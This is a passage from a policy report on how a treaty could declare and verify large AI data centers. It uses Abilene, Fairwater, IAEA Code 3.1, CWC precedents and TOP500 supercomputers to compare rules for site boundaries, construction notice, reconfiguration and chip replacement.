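Each of these sites as a whole exceeds the threshold under any plausible boundary, but the layout affects whether a rule that counts each building separately would still cover them. Such a rule would cover Abilene, since each of its eight buildings exceeds the threshold alone. Epoch AI estimates that each building can draw 147 MW, including cooling.

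A rule that counts each building separately could miss New Carlisle, a campus in Amazon's Project Rainier that is 16 times over the threshold. Epoch AI notes that a standard AWS building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI accelerators. A building with 40,000 chips as fast as the H100 would have a capacity of about 7.9 × 10^19 at 8 bits, just under the threshold, and New Carlisle may consist of buildings like that.

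Google's Pryor site is about 550 km from its data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The label "Pryor (North)" suggests that Epoch AI divides Google's buildings at Pryor into more than one entry. An inspector could not tell from Epoch AI's records whether Google uses any of these sites together, and a site rule would count them separately even if it did.

The gas turbines that power Colossus 2 are across the state line in Mississippi, "possibly to obtain faster regulatory approval", according to Epoch AI researchers quoted by TechSpot. Under a treaty, the United States would be responsible for both sites. If the state line were a national border, one government would declare the chips and another would control inspectors' access to the power meters. The treaty could require the country with the chips to name any dedicated power plant abroad, and the country with the plant to provide its meter readings.

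The opposite problem arises when unrelated companies have sites close together. While studying Meta's Prometheus data center in the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, Epoch AI found AWS and Microsoft sites nearby. It can treat these as separate because its definition requires a shared owner or operator. A rule that counted all AI chips on adjoining land, regardless of operator, could combine three competitors' chips if their plots touched. Each company could report only its own chips, so the government would have to calculate the total.

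Boundaries matter more for sites nearer the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. If the threshold were 10^20, Horinger would pass it as one site, but two equal halves would each fall below it. A dispute over what counts as one site could therefore affect China's obligations at Horinger but not American obligations at Abilene. Negotiators might notice that a loosely worded boundary would benefit one side more than the other.

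### Links between distant sites

Engineers call the links between data centers a scale-across network. Microsoft has described the most ambitious one so far, which joins its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire.

Microsoft designed each Fairwater site as a single cluster. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), one network can join hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips at 800 Gbit/s per chip. The buildings have two stories so that engineers can put racks on both floors and connect them with shorter cables. Because the cluster and the campus are nearly the same, a Fairwater site is easier to declare than an ordinary cloud data center.

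Microsoft shortens the cables inside a building but runs others across five states. The short cables connect chips that share one copy of a model. Separate copies exchange gradients only once per step, so they can be much farther apart. Light takes about 5.5 milliseconds to travel 1,100 km through fiber, which is little compared with a step lasting several seconds, so the link's capacity matters much more than this delay.

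Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that the company's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites will train one model together. Alistair Speirs, a general manager for Azure infrastructure, described "a network of sites supporting that one job". Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said that the largest models now need more than two data centers' worth of infrastructure. Microsoft gives land and power as its reasons for spreading the work out, so companies would have reason to build such networks even without a treaty.

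Microsoft's statements about linking the two sites come from a product launch. Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft had trained across both sites or gives the capacity of the link between them. The strongest published measurements are for much smaller models, such as the 12-billion-parameter one that Google researchers trained across four US regions. Microsoft's account is plausible because low-communication training needs little bandwidth, but it does not show how efficiently the two sites work as a single cluster.

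Microsoft also says that customers' jobs now include pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production, and that the network lets it assign them to different sites as needed. The two sites might run one job together in March and ten unrelated jobs in April. A treaty that counted clusters by current use would require a new declaration after each such change.

The 2023 order would have treated Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites as separate data centers, each with its own report if it passed the threshold. The proposed rule in the Federal Register has no location test, so it could treat them as a single cluster. Microsoft says that the Atlanta site also connects to its earlier AI supercomputers and to Azure's data centers around the world. If all of these links exceeded 300 Gbit/s and counted as "data center networking", the rule would combine all the sites into one cluster.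 An inspector would learn very little about any particular site from one report on a company's entire worldwide network.

### Three buildings 5 km apart

A medium-sized network shows more clearly how the rules conflict. Suppose one company operates three buildings on separate plots, each 5 km from the other two. Each building holds 20,000 H100s on a fast internal network. A link of 10 terabits per second (Tbit/s), made up of 25 channels of 400 Gbit/s, joins each pair of buildings.

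One building: 20,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 4 × 10^19 operations per second at 8 bits

Three buildings: 3 × 4 × 10^19 ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits

The links are fast enough for conventional training. For the 671-billion-parameter model in Epoch AI's example, one building could send and receive a full set of gradients over a single 10 Tbit/s link in 4.3 seconds:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 10^13 bits per second ≈ 4.3 seconds

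Over 235,000 updates, that comes to about 12 days. Each building would first have to combine the gradients from its own chips, so that it sent one set instead of thousands. Light crosses the 5 km in about 25 microseconds, so the distance adds almost no delay. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit performance, the three buildings together would perform 10^26 operations in about 24 days, compared with 73 days for one building.

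**The 2023 order** covers the buildings together only if they are one "datacenter", which it does not define. In the ordinary sense of the word, they are three datacenters, each under the threshold, so the company reports none. But Epoch AI would probably list them as one data center, because they have the same owner and are less than 10 km apart. If an official used the word that way, the company would have to report one cluster.

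The 2024 proposed rule sets no limit on the distance between machines in a cluster. The 400 Gbit/s channels exceed its 300 Gbit/s cutoff, so if the fiber counts as data center networking, the three buildings form one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second and the company files one report. If officials applied the cutoff to each port, the company could keep the buildings from counting as one cluster by splitting the link into 100 Gbit/s channels.

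**The MIRI draft** covers each building separately, since 20,000 H100s is 1,250 times the draft's limit. The three buildings also count together as a networked cluster, because the links between them far exceed 25 Gbit/s. The state's register would list three locations and the links between them. The buildings are naturally read as three facilities that together contain one cluster.

Under a **CWC-style site rule**, these are three sites because the plots do not touch, even though one company operates them all. The state declares all three if the threshold for each site is 10^19, and none if it is 10^20.

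The next table shows how many facilities each rule would cover. The American texts do not specify a precision, so the table also gives the result at 16 bits, where the three buildings together have only 5.9 × 10^19. The last column shows the result if all three buildings were on one campus.

| Rule | 5 km apart, 8 bits | 5 km apart, 16 bits | One campus, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | None | None | One, if a campus is one "datacenter" |
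| 2024 proposed rule | One | None | One |
| MIRI draft | Three, in one cluster | Three, in one cluster | One |
| CWC-style site, threshold of 10^20 | None | None | One |
| CWC-style site, threshold of 10^19 | Three | Three | One |

The same 60,000 chips can therefore result in no report, one report or three. Under the 10^20 site rule, the company can escape the treaty by putting its buildings 5 km apart and paying for fiber, with little loss in training speed. Results for low thresholds change least when the precision changes.

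### Declaring the campus

One remedy is to require a declaration for each campus above a threshold set well below the level that worries the parties. Each declaration would list the clusters on the campus and every fast link that leaves it. In the example, the state would file three declarations, each listing 20,000 H100s and two 10 Tbit/s links, with the address at the far end of each link. Officials could then add the three sites together.

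Listing links gives inspectors a cross-check, because every link has two ends. If the declaration for one address lists a link to another address and the declaration for the second address does not, inspectors know that something is missing. The OPCW compares exports and imports of chemicals in much the same way. To hide a link, an operator would have to omit it from both declarations, and the fiber, the equipment at each end and the contractor's records would remain as evidence.

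A campus also has the advantage of a fixed location, so its boundaries would not change when a provider moved jobs to another campus. Epoch AI traced the outlines of Colossus 1, Abilene and Meta's planned Hyperion campus on free satellite images, with help from published photographs and blueprints. Inspectors could check a state's map in the same way.

To cover these three buildings, the threshold would have to be below 4 × 10^19 at 8 bits, or 2 × 10^19 at 16 bits. If the company used six buildings instead, the threshold would have to be half as high. The drawback is that a lower threshold would require more declarations. The treaty could reserve inspections for campuses, or groups of linked campuses, above 10^20, just as the CWC has separate thresholds for declaration and inspection.

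### Declaring the network

The treaty could instead treat every set of linked machines as one facility, however far apart they are. This gives the most direct answer in the example, where one declaration would cover the cluster of 60,000 chips at three addresses. The Fairwater sites would also count as one facility.

The difficulty is deciding which links count. With a fixed speed, a single chain could join most of a provider's data centers, as it might at Microsoft. A bisection bandwidth test would avoid that, but it gives a strange result here. Since three equal buildings cannot be divided into equal halves without splitting one of them, the calculation cuts through a building's fast internal network:

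10,000 chips × 400 Gbit/s = 4,000 Tbit/s

That is about a third of the 12,000 Tbit/s that a full-speed network of 60,000 H100s would have. The buildings would easily pass a 1% test as one cluster, mainly because there are three of them. Two buildings joined by one 10 Tbit/s link would reach about 0.1% and fail.

An inspector could remove that quirk by measuring the network at its weakest point instead of its middle. Here, the weakest point is the 20 Tbit/s connection between any one building and the other two. The chips in that building have a combined network capacity of 8,000 Tbit/s, so the connection is 0.25% as large. Under a 1% cutoff, the buildings would count as three separate clusters, even though the company could train one large model across them by conventional methods. A 0.1% cutoff would count them as one cluster, but it would also cover more ordinary cloud links.

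A network can also cross a border. If one of the three buildings were in a neighboring country, neither government would have authority over the whole facility. Each would have to declare its own part anyway, which amounts to declaring each site separately and then adding the figures together.

### Declaring the region

A region rule looks simple because the provider already has a list of its regions. In the example, if the company placed all three buildings in one region, a single declaration would cover them, even if they were 50 km apart.

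But the company decides what a region is. It could give each of the three buildings its own region name, and no inspector could prove the name wrong. A company that builds a campus to train its own models need not have regions at all. Training is also not limited to one region, since Russinovich said developers need to be able to "train across multiple regions". A region rule would split such a run among separate declarations, and each declaration would also cover thousands of unrelated customers.

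| Arrangement | Declared by campus (threshold of 10^19) | Declared by network | Declared by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three buildings 5 km apart | Three, with the links listed | One | One to three, as the company chooses |
| Stargate Abilene | One | One or part of a larger one, depending on outside links | Depends on the label Oracle gives it |
| Fairwater Atlanta and Wisconsin | Two, with the link listed | One, possibly with the rest of Azure | Two, if Microsoft puts them in separate regions |

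Region totals could still help check campus declarations. A provider could report how many AI chips it has in each region, and the government could compare that number with the sum of the campus declarations. This would work like the CWC's national totals. A large difference would suggest undeclared buildings or many small groups of chips below the threshold.

Declaring the campus seems the best of the three remedies as a basis for a treaty, because inspectors can find a campus and the operator can't change it with a software setting. Network links would then be used to count campuses together. In the example, each building would be declared at the 10^19 level, and the listed links would bring the group under the stricter duties at 10^20.

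This would not work if the company removed the 10 Tbit/s links and trained over ordinary internet connections with a low-communication method. The three declarations would still show where the chips were, but not that the buildings were connected. The treaty would have to separately require the operator to report any job that used more than one site, and inspectors would have to check those reports against the operator's records.

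## Sites under construction, expansion or reconfiguration

A campus stays in one place, but builders finish it in stages, operators replace its chips, and engineers can regroup its machines without rewiring them. If a treaty attaches duties to a campus, its drafters must therefore also decide when a state first has to declare the campus, which later changes the state must report, and when the campus can be removed from the list.

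### Possible triggers

The duty to declare could begin at any of seven events, listed here in roughly the order they happen.

| Event | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Intention and planned size | The date, which outsiders rarely know |
| Permit | Location, floor area, any large generators | Who will use the site, and whether for AI |
| Grid contract | The most power the site can draw from the grid | The site's own generators, and its purpose |
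| Shell complete | Floor area and cooling plant | Whether there are any chips inside |
| Chips delivered | Number and type of chips, so peak capacity | Whether the chips can work together |
| Chips powered | That the site can start computing | Which jobs it runs |
| Network joined | Which chips can share a job | How long that arrangement will last |

The early events give the most warning but less reliable figures than the late ones. Many developers no longer depend on the grid, which makes grid contracts less useful. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Stargate's developers are building 6.8 gigawatts (GW) of their own generating capacity, more than the peak demand of any US city except New York.

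The decision to build is harder to date than any other event. A government usually has to authorize a nuclear plant, so it knows when the decision was made. A data center may begin with a land purchase, a loan or a board vote, and the developer may start work before it has a tenant. In most countries, a permit application is the earliest event that leaves a dated public record.

### The timeline at Abilene

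Outsiders can date several stages of a site's construction. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI uses satellite images to find when land clearing begins, when roofs go on and when construction ends.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | Decision to build | Inferred from the start of construction |
| September 2024 | Crusoe starts putting up buildings 1 and 2 | Cleanview |
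| September 2025 | Buildings 1 and 2 running | Company announcement and satellite image |
| 7 March 2026 | Buildings 5 to 8 have roofs, substation looks complete | Satellite image |
| 22 April 2026 | About 200 MW of computing equipment running | Oracle post |
| September 2026 | Oracle has delivered six buildings | Statement to investors |
| 1 November 2026 | About 824 MW of computing equipment running | Epoch AI estimate |

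The September 2025 image comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which describes both buildings as "likely fully operational" on 26 September. The chips must have arrived in the previous 12 months. None of these records gives a date for the grid contract, the chip deliveries or the joining of the network. The site runs partly on its own gas plant, so a grid contract would have understated its size.

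In March 2026, Epoch AI put the campus at 421 MW and 509,000 H100-equivalents, which matches four working buildings. Then a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running in late April. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI went back to counting only buildings 1 and 2, and moved its estimated date for buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. The published figure for one of the world's best-documented sites had therefore been about twice what was running, because a finished building looks much the same from above whether or not its racks work. Epoch AI's dates may generally be too early, since it describes each milestone as the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached that stage.

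If the November estimate is right, buildings 7 and 8 started running about eight months after they had roofs. A rule that applied once a building's shell was finished would have given inspectors that long to prepare.

A rule that applied only once the chips had power would have given inspectors almost no time. At about 127,000 H100-equivalents per building, the first building alone would have crossed a threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits when it was 40% full. Once full and running at 40% of its peak, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Inspectors who learned of the site the day it started could easily arrive after a job of that size had finished.

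### Notice of planned activity

The CWC requires states to declare the activity planned at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plant sites at least 60 days before each calendar year, and to give at least five days' notice of any activity added later. Because the requirement depends on planned activity, a chemical plant under construction need not be declared until the year before it is due to handle enough of a listed chemical to require declaration.

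For Schedule 2 sites, OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008) lists the changes that require a new notice during the year. They include:

- a plant that nobody had declared starting work above the threshold
- another listed chemical, or another type of activity, at a declared plant
- any increase in the forecast annual amount
- work that falls outside the three-month window the state gave

Lowering a forecast requires no notice, which makes sense for a treaty concerned with excess. The UK government tells companies to send these notices 10 days ahead. It also requires a site that expects no declarable activity to say so explicitly, so that an empty return isn't mistaken for a missing one. The guidance acknowledges that companies may find it "extremely difficult" to forecast a year ahead.

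Five days may be enough for a new job at a campus that inspectors already know, but it is much too short for a new site. The treaty body would need to study the plans, agree on access and perhaps install meters and cameras before the chips arrived.

The rule the US proposed in the Federal Register in 2024 used a rolling forecast instead. Companies would have emailed the Bureau of Industry and Security on 15 January, April, July and October, naming any large cluster they planned to acquire, develop or come into possession of within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. A rolling forecast avoids the uneven notice of the CWC's calendar, which gives 60 days' notice of an activity planned for 1 January and nearly 14 months' notice of one planned for late December.

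The rule did not define when "developing" a cluster begins. The notice for Abilene would have been due on 15 April 2024 if development begins when a company first puts up walls, but could have come a year later if it begins when the company installs chips.

### The IAEA's move to earlier notice

The IAEA originally accepted late notice of new nuclear facilities but later changed its rule. The rule, Code 3.1, is part of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed procedures that accompany each state's safeguards agreement. Under the 1976 version, states had to report a new facility "normally" no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), that left the agency too little time to plan and prepare its inspections.

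The agency's Board modified the code in 1992. The current model text, IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement* (2017), spreads the duty over the life of a project:

- As soon as the state decides to build or to authorize construction, whichever is earlier, it sends preliminary design information.
- At least 180 days before construction starts, it completes a questionnaire based on the building plans.
- At least 180 days before nuclear material arrives, it completes another, based on the facility as built.
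- As soon as it decides to make a significant change to the facility, it reports the proposed change.

Under a further note, a facility already under construction when the agreement takes effect counts as an existing one, and the state must report it within 60 days. An AI treaty would need this clause from the start. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a campus 20 km from Abilene that had no computing equipment running in July 2026 but should eventually hold about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Without the clause, the companies behind the campus could argue that they had decided to build it before the treaty existed and that no later event required a declaration.

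The table applies each precedent to the first two buildings at Abilene. It assumes that they began computing on 26 September 2025 and treats that date as the equivalent of the first arrival of nuclear material or the start of a chemical activity.

| Rule | Latest date for notice | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Code 3.1 | The decision to build, before September 2024 | Over 12 months |
| CWC annual forecast | 2 November 2024 | 11 months |
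| Original Code 3.1 | 30 March 2025 | 6 months |
| 2024 US proposed rule, if "developing" excludes construction | 15 April 2025 | 5 months |
| CWC rule for added activities | 21 September 2025 | 5 days |

### Iran's dispute over Code 3.1

Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it wrote to the IAEA that it would return to the old version. It then withheld updated design information on a reactor at Arak, and did not formally declare a power plant its officials had publicly announced for Darkhovin.

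The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) found that Iran could not drop the modified code on its own, because both sides must agree to any change in the Subsidiary Arrangements. But the adviser was reluctant to call Iran's move a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. That agreement requires design information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the agency had for some 22 years accepted the old code as meeting that requirement. The agency's legal complaint would have been stronger if the agreement itself had contained the deadline. An AI treaty should put the date for first notice in its main text and leave only the forms to an annex.

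Iran also argued that because the information was not yet due, inspectors had no reason to visit a reactor in its early stages of construction. The adviser rejected this because Code 3.1 covers when a state sends information, not when inspectors may check it. The adviser also found the refusal of access inconsistent with the safeguards agreement. Drafters could prevent the same argument by giving inspectors a right to visit construction sites whether or not the notice deadline has passed.

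In 2010, the UN Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified code (UN, 2011). Iran again stopped applying it in February 2021. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency has since received no early design information on any of the reactors Iran says it plans to build. Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force that does not apply the modified code.

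On 12 June 2025 Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran's atomic energy chief said the site was already built and centrifuge installation would begin immediately, according to Iran Front Page's *Iran atomic chief*. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on 13 June but canceled the visit when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that morning. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

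War explains much of that, but under the modified code the IAEA should have known about the plant before anyone built it. The case also shows that a notice needs a location, so a first notice for an AI campus should include at least coordinates and a site outline, even if the operator has not yet chosen its chips.

Requiring early notice makes late notice a violation in itself, though it does not stop a determined violator, and Iran ignored the code for years. In a June 2026 text, the agency's Board could still stress Iran's legal obligation to apply the code without having to prove what any undeclared site was for (IAEA, 2026).

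### Planned, installed and powered capacity

Most large campuses grow in phases, so a site can be below the threshold one year and above it the next. The treaty has to specify whether to count the capacity the operator plans, the chips it has installed, or the chips it has connected to power.

| Site and date | Planned H100-equivalents | Powered H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, late April 2026 | About 1.0 million | About 250,000 |
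| Shackelford, July 2026 | About 3.6 million | None |

(The powered figure for Abilene is a quarter of the final total, since two of its eight buildings were running. The number of chips installed but not yet running is not public.)

Planned capacity gives the earliest but least reliable warning. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then moved the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took up the adjoining 900 MW site. A state that had declared the full plan would have had to withdraw part of it and declare it again under another company. Epoch AI also projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents for Shackelford on one page and 4.2 million on another. A treaty that treated planned capacity as a fact would list projects that later shrink, move or never open.

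Powered capacity, by contrast, can understate how much computing a site could soon run. An operator with 120,000 H100s could keep half of them switched off and report 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, then turn on the rest within hours. Power readings would not reveal the chips that were switched off.

Installed capacity is the best basis for the threshold. It depends on a count of chips, which an inspector can repeat, and changes only when someone brings in or removes equipment. The count should include chips stored on the site, or an operator could keep racks in their crates until inspectors leave.

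On its own, a rule that applies only once a site crosses the threshold comes too late for a site built in phases. Suppose a company builds five halls, each with 25,000 H100s, and opens one every six months. The threshold is 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, or about 101,000 H100s. After four halls the site has 100,000 chips and the state has no obligations. The fifth hall takes the site over the threshold two years after the first one opened, when most of the cabling, power supply and cooling that inspectors would want to examine is already in place.

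A state should therefore give notice when the planned total for the site passes the threshold, and make its full declaration as the chips arrive. Drafters would have to prevent the company from calling each hall a separate project. One way is to add together everything on the site that the company has installed or described in a permit, power or loan application. The company has little reason to understate its plans to a bank or a power supplier, so the figures in these documents are less likely to be too low than those in a form written for a treaty body.

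A lower threshold for declarations would achieve much of this without any forecast. If the threshold were 10^19, the first hall of 25,000 chips would already be a declared facility, and each later hall would be a change to it. The modified Code 3.1 requires notice of such changes as soon as the state decides on them.

### Clusters that software can merge or divide

Operators can change the size of a cluster through software settings, without any construction. Some can also change which groups of racks are connected to each other by sending a command to an optical circuit switch. The switch steers light from one fiber to another, often with small mirrors.

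Suppose a hall holds 120,000 H100s in six blocks of 20,000, with optical switches between the blocks. The table shows how two rules would treat it under a threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits.

| How the operator has set the switches | Rule based on current configuration | Rule based on the largest possible cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Six clusters of 20,000 | Nothing to declare | One cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 |
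| Two clusters of 60,000 | Nothing to declare | One cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 |
| One cluster of 120,000 | One cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 | One cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 |

Under the current-configuration rule, the operator could join the blocks for a training run and divide them again before an inspection. Inspectors would need trustworthy logs for every day of the year just to know whether the state had a duty to declare.

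A milder version of this problem arose under the CWC with multipurpose plants, whose operators rearrange equipment and piping to make different products. States calculate such a plant's capacity as if it made one chemical all year. If it makes two Schedule 2 chemicals on separate lines, the OPCW tells states to apply the same assumption to each, even though the plant could not reach both figures at once. The declared capacity reflects what the equipment could make, however it is currently arranged. A rule based on the largest possible cluster follows the same principle.

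The main objection to counting possible links is that almost any two data centers could form one cluster if somebody bought enough equipment. The drafters would have to limit "possible" to equipment already in place, and even that leaves room for dispute. For example, buried fiber might connect two halls that have no transceivers (the devices that send and receive the light). The link does not work, but technicians could complete it in a few days. The treaty could count any link the operator could bring into use within, say, 30 days without new construction. The 30-day figure is arbitrary, but a fixed period is easier to argue about than the word "possible".

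Cloud providers would also object that they never intend to join the blocks, because they rent them to separate customers. They could qualify for a lower figure by physically separating the blocks, but a promise not to change a software setting should not be enough. Inspectors could confirm that no fiber ran between the blocks, or they could seal the ports, and the operator would have to give notice before breaking a seal.

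If the treaty counts every AI chip on a campus, the site's total stays at 120,000 however the operator sets the switches. The largest-cluster rule then matters only for links between campuses. Inspectors would still need records of the current configuration to account for training runs, but it would not affect whether the state had to declare the site.

### Replacing chips

An operator can also multiply a site's capacity by replacing its chips, without changing the building or its power supply. At NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin chips per 100 MW, 60 MW would support 24,000. The table shows the effect of replacing 60,000 H100s with those 24,000 chips, measured in TPP against a threshold of 1.6 billion.

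| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 60,000 H100s | 24,000 Rubin chips |
| Power | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| TPP | 950 million | 3.4 billion |
| Share of threshold | 59% | 210% |

The site has passed the threshold with fewer chips than before. The change may not require a new permit, satellite images would show the same roof, and electricity use would be roughly the same. A rule requiring notice only when the number of chips rose would not cover this change.

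The modified Code 3.1 again offers the better model, because it requires notice of the decision to modify. For chips, the equivalent would be notice when the operator places the purchase order, months before delivery. The treaty would need a minimum size for a reportable change, such as 10% of the site's TPP, because operators routinely replace failed chips. It should count all changes since the last declaration together, or an operator could avoid reporting by replacing 9% of the chips at a time.

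The 60,000 old H100s still amount to more than half the computing threshold, and a buyer could install them in an undeclared building. The state should report their serial numbers and destination, and the receiving state should report their arrival.

### Shutdowns and leaving the list

A data center may close for repairs, for lack of power or because its owner has run out of money. The chips remain in each case, so the site should stay on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for Schedule 2 chemicals, which looks back three years. If a plant site last exceeded the threshold in 2026, the state must still include it in the declarations of past activity it files in 2027, 2028 and 2029. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the convention looks back only one year.

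Under nuclear safeguards, a state must still report on a facility after it is damaged. After the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA asked Iran for a special report on each affected facility and the material in it. The agency still counted the bombed plants among Iran's 22 declared facilities. By November 2025 it had not received the report and had lost track of the uranium it had previously verified there. A chip cluster damaged by fire or attack would raise the same accounting problem, because someone could salvage working chips from the wreckage.

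The CWC does not require notice when a site closes. States are "encouraged" to tell the OPCW when a Schedule 2 site stops its declarable activities, using a voluntary form. The 2024 US proposed rule was stricter. After its last notice of applicable activities, a company would have had to send seven quarterly statements that it had nothing to report. If the last notice came on 15 January 2027, the final statement would have been due on 15 October 2028.

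Read strictly, the rule did not count running an existing cluster as an activity. A company that finished its cluster and changed nothing could have sent seven statements of no activity and then stopped reporting while the cluster was still running. An AI treaty should start any such period of follow-up reporting when the chips are removed.

A site should come off the list only after the operator has removed enough chips to fall below the threshold, the state has reported where they went, and inspectors have confirmed both. Annual statements for two or three years after that would help catch an operator that refilled the empty hall. The hall would still have its power and cooling, so it could be running again far sooner than a new building. The treaty could also set the exit level lower than the entry level. If sites enter at 10^19 operations per second and leave only below 5 × 10^18, an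 operator near the entry level could not drop off the list by selling a few racks before each declaration and buying them back afterward.

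## Scientific supercomputers and national laboratories

A treaty with a declaration threshold of 10^19 operations per second would cover some machines unrelated to AI companies. Governments and universities use supercomputers to simulate the climate, earthquakes, new materials and nuclear weapons, and many of these machines now run on the same kinds of chips as AI data centers. Their operators will probably ask for an exemption.

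### Why scientists and AI developers count differently

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, using High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, compared with about three for a 16-bit number. The extra precision matters in simulations because each step starts from the result of the previous one, so rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI training tolerates shorter numbers because each gradient is only an estimate based on a small sample of the data.

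A machine's rank on the TOP500 list is a poor guide to its AI capacity. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, a Chinese system in Shenzhen, came first with 2.198 exaflops on the HPL benchmark (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). It also gives results for HPL-MxP, a benchmark that does most of its arithmetic at lower precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine ranks fourth on HPL-MxP with 7.9 exaflops, 3.6 times its HPL score. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, leads with 16.7 exaflops, 9.2 times its HPL score. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* attributes LineShine's small gain mainly to its lack of accelerators.

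El Capitan's HPL-MxP result is only a sixth of the American threshold of 10^20, but a treaty would more likely use peak capacity.

### Converting the leading machines

The first five rows of the table are the top five systems on the November 2026 list, in order. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives LineShine's peak rates and the number of nodes (computers) in El Capitan and Frontier. The node counts for Aurora and JUPITER are the ones their operators publish. Where no system total was available, the 16-bit and 8-bit figures are the number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's rating per chip.

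| System | Processors that do most of the work | 64-bit peak | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | About 45,000 LX2 processors, no accelerators | 2.7 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 4.0 × 10^19 (integers) | 11,000 |
| El Capitan, US | About 46,000 AMD MI300A | 2.7 × 10^18 | 4.5 × 10^19 | 9.0 × 10^19 | 45,000 |
| Frontier, US | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 2.0 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^19 (integers) | 15,000 |
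| Aurora, US | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 2.0 × 10^18 | 5.3 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^20 (integers) | 54,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 4.8 × 10^19 | 24,000 |
| CNIS, China | 45,056 accelerators | 1.5 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^19 | Not given | 21,000 |
| Lux, US | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 3.2 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 10,000 |

None of these systems reaches 10^20 at 64 or 16 bits. At 8 bits, only Aurora exceeds it, by about 7%, and only if integer operations count. The rest of the top ten are smaller. HPC7, an Italian machine in sixth place, uses the same chips as El Capitan and has less than a third of its HPL score, so its 8-bit peak should be below 3 × 10^19. The seven systems in the table add up to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of the Colossus 2 site.

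A threshold of 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits would cover all seven, though Lux and LineShine would only just qualify. Neither the location test nor the network test would exclude any of them. El Capitan occupies 557 square meters, small enough to meet the US export definition of a supercomputer, and each LineShine node has 1,600 Gbit/s of network bandwidth.

All of them are hundreds or thousands of times over MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and much smaller scientific machines exceed it too. The French supercomputer Jean Zay has a section with 1,456 H100s and a 64-bit peak of 125.9 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). At that ratio, 16 H100s would peak at 1.4 petaflops. A machine now needs a measured 2.857 petaflops to make the TOP500, so any H100 system on the list is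 over MIRI's limit.

It is less clear whether a treaty would cover the 209 systems on the list that have no accelerators. A treaty that counted only "AI accelerators" would leave out one of them, LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, even though its LX2 processors have built-in matrix units that can train models. Under the US export formula, an LX2 has a TPP of about 3,900 at 16 bits and 7,700 at 8 bits, so it exceeds the export threshold of 4,800 only at 8 bits. A treaty should count any processor with enough AI capacity, whatever its maker calls it.

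Even the public figures for these machines are not exact enough for a low threshold. Dongarra says El Capitan has 11,520 nodes in one place and 11,424 in another. With four chips per node, the difference is 384 chips, about 24 times MIRI's limit.

### What a scientific machine could train

At 40% of its 16-bit peak, El Capitan would need about 64 days to perform 10^26 operations and about 15 hours to perform 10^24, the total that MIRI's draft bans.

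Actual training on scientific machines has been slower. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes a model, trained on LineShine and another Chinese machine, CNIS, that predicts the forces between atoms. Over 1,000 training steps with an 11.5-billion-parameter version, CNIS sustained 0.76 exaflops, or 26% of its 32-bit peak, and LineShine sustained 1.03 exaflops, or 21%. At its measured speed, CNIS would need 15 days to reach 10^24 operations and over four years to reach 10^26.

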